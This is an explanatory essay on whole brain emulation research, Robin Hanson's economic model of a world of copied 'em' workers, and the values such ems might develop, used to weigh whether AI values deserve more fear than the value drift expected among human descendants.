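# Brain emulation economies as a test of whether AI values are worse than future human values

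## What brain emulations are and why they bear on fears about AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan, accurate enough to behave as the original person would. Writers on the subject call the resulting mind an em. Nobody is close to making a human em, but neuroscientists and philosophers have done serious work on the idea, and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University tried in *The Age of Em* (2016) to predict what a society of ems would be like.

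Hanson's answer was a competitive "em economy" in which ems do most of the work and employers copy them at will. Many people today would dislike the habits and values of its inhabitants, but Hanson did not regard it as a catastrophe. Plenty of people do think it would be a catastrophe if AI systems with unfamiliar values inherited the future, and we can use ems to ask whether these two attitudes are consistent.

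### From a brain to a program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the roadmap that researchers in the field still start from. It was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a 2007 workshop, and it divides emulation into three steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each one under an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete wiring diagram.

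Running a wiring diagram as an emulation requires a mathematical model of how each type of cell responds to its inputs. The simplest models add up the incoming signals and fire at a threshold. More detailed ones, such as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, track currents through the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry that sets the numbers in these equations, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds a step before the scan. Researchers record activity in the living brain, then use the recordings to fit the model and later to check it. Finally, the model needs a virtual or robotic body that turns its motor signals into movement and sends sensations back.

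Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from mere simulation. Write a system's state at time t as x(t), its inputs as I and its outputs as O(t), with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system simulates the first if, from a matching start, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its states also evolve by the rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would have the memory or report that it had none. Brains are probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original moment by moment. A realistic standard is a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own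 noise.

Brain emulation depends on several assumptions, two of which matter here. The first is scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail, coarser than atoms, below which the details don't affect what the brain does. The consensus at the 2007 workshop was that this level lay between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each cell. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. The second assumption is that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it. If a model includes all the brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact, it should be intelligent even if nobody knows how the intelligence arises. This is why ems could conceivably arrive before human-level AI.

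Sandberg and Bostrom also rank degrees of success. They place an em that could do all the tasks of some ordinary human job at a different level from one that is conscious or one that is the same person as its original. An em economy needs only the first kind, which they think involves no strong metaphysical assumptions.

### Copying, speed and editing

Nearly everything Hanson predicts follows from three properties of ems. One is that anyone with the file and the hardware can copy an em. In *Book Review*, posted on Slate Star Codex when the book came out, Scott Alexander imagines Google with a thousand openings for programmers. It finds one brilliant, hard-working woman and runs a thousand copies of her. Wages then fall to the cost of the hardware.

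Ems can also run at different speeds. With enough parallel hardware, an em could experience a century in one calendar week. An em could save money by running very slowly.

Engineers can also edit emulations. Hanson expects people to understand brains well enough to make what he calls mind tweaks, small deliberate changes to the model such as stronger concentration or weaker sexual desire, but not well enough to design new minds. Alexander points out that this research could move fast. Today's experimenters hold back because they might kill or damage the patient. With emulations, they could run controlled trials on thousands of identical copies and reload any that went wrong.

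### Where the research stands

It is easiest to see how far brain emulation still has to go by looking at one animal at a time. Most of the entries below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly's neuron count comes from *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) and covers the male's whole central nervous system.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | What the best models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
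| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from several individuals | Crawling, steering towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Some eye-movement control, swimming to follow visual motion |
| Fruit fly | about 166,700 | Complete for both a male nervous system and a female brain | Responses of feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
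| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | Nothing individual; only tests of computing scale |

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later nobody has fully emulated it. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 detailed neurons, 96 muscles and the surrounding fluid, and it reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving toward something attractive. Its builders checked their cell models against electrical recordings from five neurons and extrapolated to the rest. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, an ability modellers still hope to reproduce. No worm model includes the more than 300 neuropeptides (slow-acting signalling molecules) that real worms use. When experimenters stimulated single neurons and measured the responses of others, across 23,433 pairs,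 the signals often didn't follow the paths the wiring diagram predicted, because some signals bypass the synapses.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same survey, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation. No one has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Computing power is not the main constraint. A mouse brain modelled with simple neurons needs around 0.1 petaflops, which a single modern graphics chip can deliver, although the model would need several times the chip's memory.

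The San Francisco start-up Eon Systems nevertheless announced in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and is connected to a virtual body, and that the brain model is based on a 2024 paper. Eon's own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the fly as a first step and a work in progress. Critics wanted more evidence than a video. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model steered the body when apparently no spinal cord was modelled between them, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

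In the sharpest reply, *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), working with Bingni Brunton and others at the University of Washington, connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The combination walked like a fly. A worm has no legs and its nervous system contains nothing about walking, so the realism must have come from the training. A virtual animal's convincing movement may therefore have very little to do with the brain it supposedly copies. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, makes a similar complaint about the September craze for fly brains that play video games, saying that most of the demos whose code he could find lack a working loop from sensation to movement.

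Sandberg and Bostrom proposed that researchers train an animal, scan it, and see whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. The result would bear on whether an emulation keeps the values of its original, and getting an emulated fly to walk doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which looks very optimistic because the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely mapped is a five-hundredth of the whole.

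### Value drift and the parity claim

People who worry about AI often worry about values. Value drift is change over time in what a population or lineage of minds cares about. It can happen because individuals' values change or because children differ from their parents. It can also happen through selection, where some types of mind are copied more than others, so the population's values change even though no individual's do.

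Copying makes selection very fast. Suppose that of a hundred ems, ninety-nine want their evenings free and one is happy to work all night. If employers make ten thousand copies of that one, the share of willing night-workers goes from 1% to 99%, even though no em has changed its mind. Alexander points out that the same applies to moral objections. Even if something horrified nearly everyone, an em economy could get around their objections by copying the few who didn't mind it.

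A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers or users would endorse. The standard fear is that such systems will become powerful and fill the future with things humans do not value.

The parity claim is that AI values differing from ours deserve no more fear than the value change we should expect among human descendants, including ems. Human values have already changed a lot and will presumably keep changing. If AI values end up no further from ours than our descendants' values would, it seems odd to fear only the AI values. Hanson came close to this claim in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he doubted that AI was much worse than other futures in how much value it was likely to destroy. The claim is only about how the two fears compare, so someone who accepts it could worry less about AI or much more about descendants.

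Ems are useful for testing the claim because they have human origins but live under conditions like those of AI. An em starts out as a human being, with a childhood, friends and a conscience. It then lives under conditions no human has faced, in which other people can copy it, speed it up, edit it and end it, and in which the copies that earn enough to support themselves multiply. If the resulting society looks like a disaster, then human origins are not enough to keep the future good. If it looks acceptable, the objection to AI has to be about something other than strange values, and the critic needs to explain what that is.

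### Whether ems would come first

The scenario in Hanson's book depends on ems arriving before human-level AI, since an economy with cheap artificial workers would have little use for copied ones. He thought ems might take about a century. He based his AI estimate on informal conversations with experienced researchers, who told him that their own subfields had covered perhaps 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. According to Slate Star Codex, Hanson took 400 years as a minimum.

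Alexander objected that Hanson was holding the two forecasts to different standards. Published surveys of AI researchers gave typical estimates of under fifty years, but Hanson set them aside in favour of his own conversations. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson consulted no neuroscientists about ems and cited only a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also did not believe that AI progress would continue at a constant pace, since a richer world would spend more on AI. Hanson's evidence that extra funding produces little progress was a study of government spending on crop research. Alexander thought the history of technology also counted against Hanson's forecasts, since engineers built cars without imitating muscle and aeroplanes that do not flap their wings.

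Hanson told AI Impacts that he distrusted the surveys because researchers give much later dates when asked when most people will lose their jobs than when asked when computers will be able to do most things, though the answers should be close. He also thought that each AI boom had produced demonstrations that impressed people more than they should have, and that long experience in the field was the best guide to how much work remained. In that interview, he still estimated that AI was at least a century away, and possibly several.

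This was a minority view in 2019 and is much harder to defend in 2026. AI systems now write working software and converse competently on most subjects, while the best emulation of a worm has fewer than half its neurons. AI is also used in emulation research, where automated tracing helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 to about $100. Hanson could fairly reply that no machine yet does everything a person can. But for ems to come first, AI would have to stall short of that point until researchers had progressed from emulating flies to emulating mice and then people. A recent memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, assumes that AI will come first and considers whether emulations could arrive soon enough to make advanced AI safer.

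The comparison does not depend on the forecast, though. Hanson himself claimed only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 10% of possible futures, or 30% if his main assumptions held. The parity claim is about how we should judge a world in which human minds, copied and selected, had come to hold certain values, and we can judge that world without expecting it to arrive. The comparison still requires a plausible account of how ems would live and what they would come to want. If competition would not push them towards the lives Hanson describes, readers who recoil from his world learn nothing about how far human values can drift.

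## The economic model of a world of copied workers

Hanson first set out the economics of ems, which he then called "uploads", in a 1994 article for the magazine *Extropy*. *The Age of Em* covers many more topics, but its main economic result is already in that article. When people can copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware, they will keep making copies until the wage falls to the cost of running one more.

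### Why the wage falls

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If lawyers' wages were high enough, an investor could even lend the copy the price of its hardware, and the copy could repay the loan out of its salary and still be glad to exist.

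The lawyer therefore has a threshold income, and she will agree to more copies as long as lawyers earn more than that. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. Other lawyers may have higher thresholds, or refuse to be copied at all, but they can't keep the wage up as long as a few competent people are willing to be copied for less. A large fraction of working lawyers end up being copies of her, and the lawyers who held out lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before.

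Write w(L) for the yearly wage when there are L workers, and c for the yearly cost of running one more. While w(L) is above c, whoever finances a copy can make a profit of w(L) − c, so somebody does, and L rises. Entry stops when

w(L) = c.

The price of bread falls in the same way when anyone can open a bakery. Human labour has been an exception because it takes more than twenty years to produce another lawyer, and investors can't own what that lawyer earns.

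In a fuller account to Gizmodo, Hanson described c as the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Training adds little to c when there are many copies. If it costs $1 million to train an em for some job, a hundred copies have to earn back $10,000 each, but a million copies have to earn back only $1 each.

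In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of hardware and utility costs once there are 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs and 1,000 useful mind tweaks. Most of the premium for talent would disappear too. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he points out that when anyone can copy the most skilled ems, they are as plentiful as any others. Employers who now limit their use of lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors would hire more of them.

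Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2009), argues that people today are rich because economies grew faster than anyone could produce well-trained people, which raised wages. Farming economies doubled about every thousand years, so the population had time to catch up, and most farmers lived near subsistence. Industrial economies double about every fifteen years. Families can't keep pace with that growth, but factories that make em hardware could.

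The argument has a gap between the lawyer's threshold and the cost of hardware. Hanson conceded in 1994 that few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence. If everyone capable held out for more, wages would settle at the lowest figure any of them accepted. He expected wages to fall below this because the rare people who would accept less would be the ones copied. The full result therefore depends on selection as well as on supply and demand.

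### How output can soar while wages fall

Falling wages usually go with a slump, so it seems odd to predict them alongside the biggest boom in history. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives a formal model in which both happen. It covers any machine that can substitute for a human worker, and he names uploads as one way to get there. Output is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ,

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers. Competition pays each worker the value of what one extra worker adds, which here is αY/L.

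At first machine workers cost too much and nobody builds any. L is then just the number of humans, so wages go up whenever output per person goes up, as they have for two centuries. Once machine workers are worth building, investors build them until a worker earns just what its computer has to earn. That gives

w = (i + d) · P,

where P is the price of the computer, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. If i and d are steady, wages fall exactly as fast as computer prices do.

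Hanson then gives the model numbers he considers conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years. Without machine workers, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, while with them it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. After six years at the faster rate, output is about fifteen times larger. Total wages have grown by the same factor, but about 120 times as many workers share them, so the wage is an eighth of what it was.

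A human could not live on the lower wage, but an em could still afford to run on it because the cost of hardware, its main expense, has fallen just as far. The em would keep little of the wage, since most of it goes to whoever owns the hardware.

Rapid growth is a safer prediction than falling wages. Trammell and Korinek, economists at Stanford and the University of Virginia, find that full automation of production robustly raises growth and lowers labour's share of income. But they find that wages can rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. In Hanson's own model, human wages again rise with the economy if jobs that customers want only humans to do keep a fifth of labour's old share of output. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

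### Rest, spurs and slow retirement

Copying also changes how much of a worker's time an employer has to pay for. A human who works eight hours a day also has to live through the other sixteen, so the wage has to cover all twenty-four. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander describes several ways to avoid paying for the hours not worked.

Suppose an em spends every day on holiday. Each morning, a firm makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Of the 1,001 ems running, 1,000 are at work, or 99.9%. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work rested and cheerful, and the holiday adds only 0.1% to the firm's hardware bill.

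For some jobs, the firm would do better to swap workers more often than every twenty-four hours. Alexander's example is a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember one day's work on the next. The firm lets her sleep for one night and saves a copy of her as she wakes, which it can reuse for any number of shifts. When a working copy gets tired, it finishes its current operation, and then the firm deletes it and starts a fresh copy for the next patient.

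The tired copy is what Hanson calls a spur, an em made for a short task and then ended or retired. He thinks spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. This is roughly what one would expect, since an em that works eight to twelve hours a day uses two to three hours of hardware time for each hour of work. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, often on tasks of about an hour. But whatever a spur learns on the job is lost when the spur ends. In a comment on Econlib, Hanson said that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers, so some ems would have to be kept running.

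Alexander also suggests running an em at a thousand times normal speed during its holiday, so that it gets a week off and is back at work in ten minutes. But Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so those ten minutes would cost the employer about as much as a week at normal speed.

Ems can afford to retire by slowing down because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed. Suppose it costs $100 a year to run an em at normal speed, and an em has saved only $10. At 1% interest, the savings earn ten cents a year, which pays for a thousandth of normal speed. The em can live on that indefinitely, experiencing about one week every twenty years. The danger is that the world around it moves so fast that a war or revolution that destroys its data centre might be centuries away for working ems but only minutes away for the retiree.

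### How fast, and for how long

In Hanson's formal model, the economy doubles every 18 months, ten times faster than today's. In the book he settles on a doubling time of one month, based on two rougher estimates.

One reason Hanson expects an em economy to grow fast is how quickly factories can reproduce themselves. He says that today's machine shops and factories take about one to three months to make a mass of machines comparable to the ones they contain. He also cites 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. Today's economy doesn't double every month because the new machines would have nobody to run them. Ems remove that limit, since a factory that makes computers is also making workers. Hanson thinks this matters much more than the speed of ems, which he thinks should add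 little to growth.

The other estimate comes from history. Hanson estimates that the forager population doubled every quarter of a million years, the farming economy every thousand years and the industrial economy every fifteen, so growth sped up about 250-fold at the first transition and 67-fold at the second. Another transition of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range is a week to a month, which is faster than these round numbers support. Both ranges rest on only two past transitions.

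Bryan Caplan, an economist and friend of Hanson's, attacked both estimates on Econlib. He called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, scarce natural resources and suitable locations, and that if ems are bad at even one crucial task, humans will have to do it at human speed. Similarly, a printer that can make 95% of its own parts still has to wait for the other 5%. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He seems right that the replication times are closer to a lower limit than to a forecast. But the wage result holds without monthly doubling, as long as people can make ems faster than the economy creates well-paid work for them.

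Another of Caplan's readers asked what the ems would produce. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. Much of the growth would therefore consist of more ems and more equipment to run them.

Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two. Each earlier era lasted roughly seven to ten doublings of the economy before a faster way of growing replaced it, and if the economy doubles every month, ten doublings take less than a year. The era would seem much longer to the ems, because Hanson thinks the typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed and so experience two thousand years in two calendar years.

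### Humans as owners

Biological humans could not compete for jobs in this economy, so they would live on their investments. They would own everything at the start, and if they kept a constant share of the capital, their income would grow as fast as total output while wages collapsed. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 in a fund that kept pace with it would be worth about $4 million after a year. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink, but total human wealth to grow very quickly. Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely that humans would go on consuming well above subsistence, while the far more numerous machines would earn only enough to subsist.

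Ems wouldn't save and get rich in the same way, partly because of their speed. A month is about 83 years to an em running at a thousand times human speed, so an investment that doubles every month yields less than 1% per year of the em's experience. The em would have to work and pay its hardware bills through all those years. Hanson made the general point in 1994, when he wrote that interest rates would seem smaller to fast uploads and that slower individuals would be much more tempted to save.

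Humans with no savings, pension or government transfers would get nothing from the boom. In Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, Hanson tells a reader that humans need to buy assets before they lose the ability to earn wages. In 1994 he suggested letting people sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds, but he admitted that many might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. So when he claims that almost everyone could be better off, he is describing a possibility.

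### What each assumption supports

Hanson puts his confidence in his analysis at only 30% if his main assumptions hold and 10% overall. If the analysis is no use when those assumptions fail, these figures imply that he gave the assumptions about a one-in-three chance. The figures also apply to the whole book, including its guesses about swearing and cooling pipes. The wage result depends on far fewer assumptions, so it deserves more confidence than the rest, at least in a world that has cheap ems and still needs their labour.

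Free entry matters most for the wage. If only one copy clan could do a certain job, it could charge far more than the cost of another copy, as a software company with a unique product can. Early clans might have this power. Hanson thinks that if scanning were expensive, copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. Output would still rise, but by less, because the clan would limit its numbers to keep its price high.

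Rival clans could also agree to limit their numbers, because each upload that copies itself lowers wages for the others. Hal Finney made this point in a mailing list message that Hanson (2000) answered. Hanson had argued that highly copied uploads must prefer many poor copies to one rich one, because that is what they chose. Finney's point is that they could all choose to copy and all regret the result. I think this is a good objection to Hanson's cheerful reading of low wages, but wages would still fall. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, observed that a single member who accepts a lower wage is enough to destroy a clan's margin, and a new clan of that member's copies takes over the work.

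If one company owned all the computers, it could restrict supply and raise the rent. Ems would still earn only enough to pay for their hardware, so they would be no better off. But there would be fewer of them, the economy would grow more slowly, and the profits would go to the company's shareholders instead of to humans in general.

Several parts of the model depend on property rights. Investors won't lend to new copies unless they expect to be repaid, and Hanson suggests that they could refuse to lend to any clan with a member who had deliberately defaulted. Theft is a worse problem, because someone who stole a trained em could sell its labour without paying for its training, and then nobody could recover the cost of training the next one. Stolen copies might also be enslaved, although Hanson argues that slavery would bring in little profit when free workers cost barely more than their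 hardware. Humans depend entirely on their property because they earn no wages. If ems took that property, the em economy could carry on much as before without humans.

A cap on copying would undo the wage result by keeping the number of workers below what the market would otherwise create. Each worker would then be worth more than it cost to run, and whoever held the right to make copies could collect the difference. Growth would also slow, because labour would again be scarce. Hanson accepts that regulation could limit copying but thinks it would take strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance. Under his growth estimates, a national cap would be fragile. If one country held to ordinary growth while an equally large neighbour doubled every month, the neighbour's economy would be about four thousand times larger within a year. If bottlenecks slowed growth, as Caplan expects, regulators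 would have more time and a cap would be more feasible.

Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them. A tax of t per copy raises the cost of running one from c to c + t. The wage rises by the same amount, but the em pays the increase to the government, so its after-tax income doesn't change. The revenue could compensate humans who had lost their wages. Hanson notes that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

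A more basic problem with guaranteeing ems an income is that their numbers could grow faster than the money to pay them. Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a scheme guaranteeing uploads a minimum income would very quickly go bankrupt if they could copy themselves without limit, even with very fast economic growth. Suppose a government promises every em $100 a year and its budget doubles every month. If one em and all its copies copied themselves daily, there would be about a billion of them after thirty days, each owed $100 a year from a budget that had only doubled. Hardware shortages would stop the copying before then, but they would do so by making the promise impossible to keep. Settling space wouldn't help for long either because, as Bostrom notes, even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, while a population of copies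 can grow exponentially.

A government could get around this by paying a fixed sum for each original human and letting the copies share it, but each copy would then get less as the clan grew. Keeping every em comfortably above subsistence requires a limit on how many there are. Ems could then afford to turn down work, and employers would have much less power to fill the world with copies of those willing to work hardest for the least pay.

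## Predicted work habits and values, and the record behind them

Hanson thinks the typical em would be a very able person with at least fifty years of subjective experience, who works about twelve hours a day and is probably married, religious and fond of the job. Some of these traits would come from low wages, some from employers' choice of whom to copy, and some from the odd conditions of life as software, and each cause needs its own kind of evidence.

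### The typical em

Hanson says in the introduction to *The Age of Em* that competition would leave most ems as copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs. That is one in eight million of the world's eight billion people. He compares them with Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. A month after the book came out, he spoke of "the best few hundred humans" in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016). He expects the first scans, which would destroy the brain, to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to include young people, who learn better.

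His main predictions sort by cause roughly as follows.

| Predicted trait | Poverty | Choice of whom to copy | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work fills half or more of waking life | Ems can barely pay for their hardware | Employers prefer workaholics | |
| Very high ability | | Copies of the best cost no more to run than copies of anyone else | |
| Calm about the ending of copies | Spurs save money | People who mind won't make spurs | Other copies with nearly the same memories carry on |
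| Loyalty to the copy clan | | | Members know each other very well, and the clan is legally liable for what they do |
| Weaker sexual interest | | Employers may prefer it, or produce it with mind tweaks | Ems don't need sex to reproduce |
| Values nearer those of farmers | Ems can't afford the habits of the rich | Married and religious people tend to be more productive | Em work feels unnatural |

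People have worked long hours both out of necessity and by choice. At the start of the twentieth century, textile workers and farm hands worked excessive hours because they had no alternative and few laws protected them. The more recent rise in American working hours comes mainly from professionals, who often choose long hours for self-esteem and job satisfaction. Hanson's ems would have both reasons to work long hours, since they would earn low wages like the textile workers and be as drawn to work as these professionals.

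The prediction that ems would be calm about endings relies least on psychology. Hanson thinks an em would see the end of a spur as a question about what to remember rather than as dying. Slate Star Codex points out that the prediction hardly depends on whether this attitude is correct, since employers can copy the few people who hold it. Surveys of how most people feel about death are therefore weak evidence of how ems would feel.

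The prediction of clan loyalty is at the other extreme, because it depends almost entirely on conditions nobody has lived in. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. A clan could advise a member from the experience of millions of nearly identical lives, which no family can do. Twins are the closest human case, but they don't share memories of having been one person in childhood.

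Hanson says that ems might suppress their sexual interest, as eunuchs did, but that demand for sex and long-term partners would probably persist.

### From foragers to farmers and partly back

Hanson bases his prediction about values on a theory of history. He thinks humans evolved to find foraging life natural. Foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50, shared food, and enforced norms against bragging, violence and giving orders. Farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, required people to stay in one place, defend property, obey superiors and do harder, duller work. In Hanson's account, farming cultures got people to do these things through stronger pressure to conform and religions with moralising gods.

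Industry then made people rich, which weakened the threats behind those pressures. Hanson thinks people have been drifting back towards forager habits since, with more leisure, art, travel and promiscuity and less deference. Work is the exception, because schools and firms impose more ranking and more detailed orders than most farmers would have accepted. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying people are now hyper-farmers at work and foragers at home. Ems would be poor again and do very unnatural work, so Hanson expects them to return to something like farmer values, including marriage, religion, hard work and trust in authority.

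Hanson's theory makes sense only if poverty and unnatural work must occur together to produce farmer values, as they did for farmers and would for ems. Poverty alone isn't enough, because Hanson says foragers and farmers both lived near subsistence but had nearly opposite values. Rich people today do plenty of unnatural work and still have forager habits at home, so that isn't enough either.

Even then, one difference between ems and farmers weakens the prediction. Farming cultures needed strong pressure to get ordinary people to behave in ways that felt wrong, but an em economy could copy people who love the work and would happily do it twelve hours a day without a stern religion to make them. The better employers are at choosing such workers, the less reason there is for farmer-style pressure to return.

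Hanson revised the theory on Overcoming Bias seven years after he first explored it, and the new version makes the prediction less certain. In the new version, people who feel safe settle matters by talking as a group and tolerate eccentrics, while people who feel threatened value toughness and loyalty and rely on close allies. People differ in how much danger it takes to make them switch. Wealth matters partly because it makes people safer, but ems would be poor and in many ways safe. They needn't suffer hunger, sickness or accidental death, but they would have reason to fear the theft of their minds, so it isn't obvious whether they would feel safe or threatened.

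Alexander offered a similar theory in 2013 that leads to different predictions. In the passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Alexander says that right-wing attitudes suit tiny, unstable bands in a hostile wilderness, while left-wing attitudes suit secure, technologically advanced societies. Hanson found much of this compatible with his own view, but he associates foragers with the left, whereas Alexander associates small bands in the wilderness with the right. Alexander's theory also implies that a secure em city should lean left.

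### Hours and values in the record

Hanson says that farmers had less leisure than foragers and that leisure has risen steadily in the industrial era. But his chapter on past eras doesn't give the number of hours worked in any era, so nobody could derive a twelve-hour day from it. He also says that people in poor nations place more value on hard work, but that doesn't tell us how long they work.

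Hanson has better evidence about values, from cross-national surveys, especially those analysed by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. National values vary mainly along two independent dimensions. On the first, people in poor countries put more weight on conformity, security, religion and patriotism, while people in rich countries put more weight on self-direction, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. The second runs from places that stress achievement and the small family, such as the United States, to places that stress humility and the larger community, such as Russia. Community values are more common where people grow more rice, where there is more disease and where farming began earlier. Hanson says that most theories of these patterns imply stronger community values in denser regions. Em cities would be extremely dense, so these theories give some support to his prediction of clan loyalty,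 although a clan is a very unusual community.

A survey that compares rich and poor countries can't establish that money causes the differences in values, since the countries also differ in their schools, governments and histories. It is even weaker evidence about the case that matters here, in which a rich society becomes poor. The original humans would probably include many people from rich countries, and their copies would take their values with them into poverty. Hanson also points out that over two centuries books have mentioned "duties" and "charity" less, and "rights" and "markets" more. This fits his account, but it tracks only what people published during a single long rise in income.

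On Econlib, Caplan disputes the pattern Hanson relies on. He says income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, because rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. He gives no figures either. If he is right, poverty might make ems more traditional about marriage and religion and also keener on redistribution, which would threaten humans who planned to live on their investments.

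### Fatigue and breaks

To work out how ems would spend the working day, Hanson turns to research on tired humans. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says that mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work, and that rest restores it at 1% a minute. Suppose somebody works for W minutes and then rests for R minutes, just long enough to make up the loss. Then

0.1 × W = 1 × R, so R = W/10.

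An hour of work lowers performance by 6%, and six minutes of rest restore it. Breaks therefore take up 6 of every 66 minutes, or about 9% of the day. A twelve-hour day would include about 65 minutes of breaks.

Hanson bases his hour-long spurs on his claim that people can work for an hour or two between breaks, but the two rates don't imply that length. Average performance during a spell of W minutes is 1 − 0.0005W, which is 94% for two hours, 97% for one hour and 99.5% for ten minutes, and breaks take an eleventh of the day in every case. By these numbers, the best plan would be to stop every few minutes, unless stopping has some other drawback.

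Skipping breaks accounts for little of the saving from spurs. A worker who alternates an hour of work with six minutes of rest produces about 88% of full output per hour of hardware, while a spur that ends after its hour produces 97%, or a tenth more. Most of the twofold or threefold saving that Hanson expects from spurs must therefore come from skipping sleep and leisure.

Hanson cites two studies for these rates. *Momentary work recovery* (Trougakos and Hideg, 2009) is a review of how different kinds of break affect people's psychological resources, and its abstract mentions no rates per minute. The other study is a 2012 paper by Amin Alvanchi and colleagues about working hours in construction, which grew out of Alvanchi's doctoral thesis.

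For his thesis, *Incorporating the Effects of Complex Dynamic Interactions in the Construction Decision Making*, Alvanchi (2011) built a computer model of a steel fabrication shop and needed a figure for mental fatigue. He took the 0.1% from an experiment by Smit and colleagues, who had people do a demanding task for 50 minutes. Smit and colleagues found no significant decline on undemanding tasks, so the rate shouldn't apply to office work in general.

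Alvanchi derived the 1% from an older rule, not from a measurement of recovery. The rule says that mental work requires a rest allowance of 10%, meaning that rest should last a tenth as long as the work before it. For that to be enough, people must recover ten times as fast as they tire, which gives 1% a minute. Hanson's argument is circular because he uses the 1% to show that people need to rest for about a tenth of the day, and the 1% was itself derived by assuming roughly that much rest.

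Studies that measure recovery have found mixed results. *Recovery experiences*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis based on repeated surveys of workers during the day, found that restorative breaks affected attention within the same two-hour period, but that restorative evenings did little for attention the next day. In *The impact of within-day work breaks on daily recovery processes*, Chinese office workers reported less fatigue after breaks when researchers also questioned them just before each break, but the researchers found no significant effect without the earlier questions. Breaks probably help, but these findings don't justify basing a timetable on a recovery rate of exactly 1% a minute.

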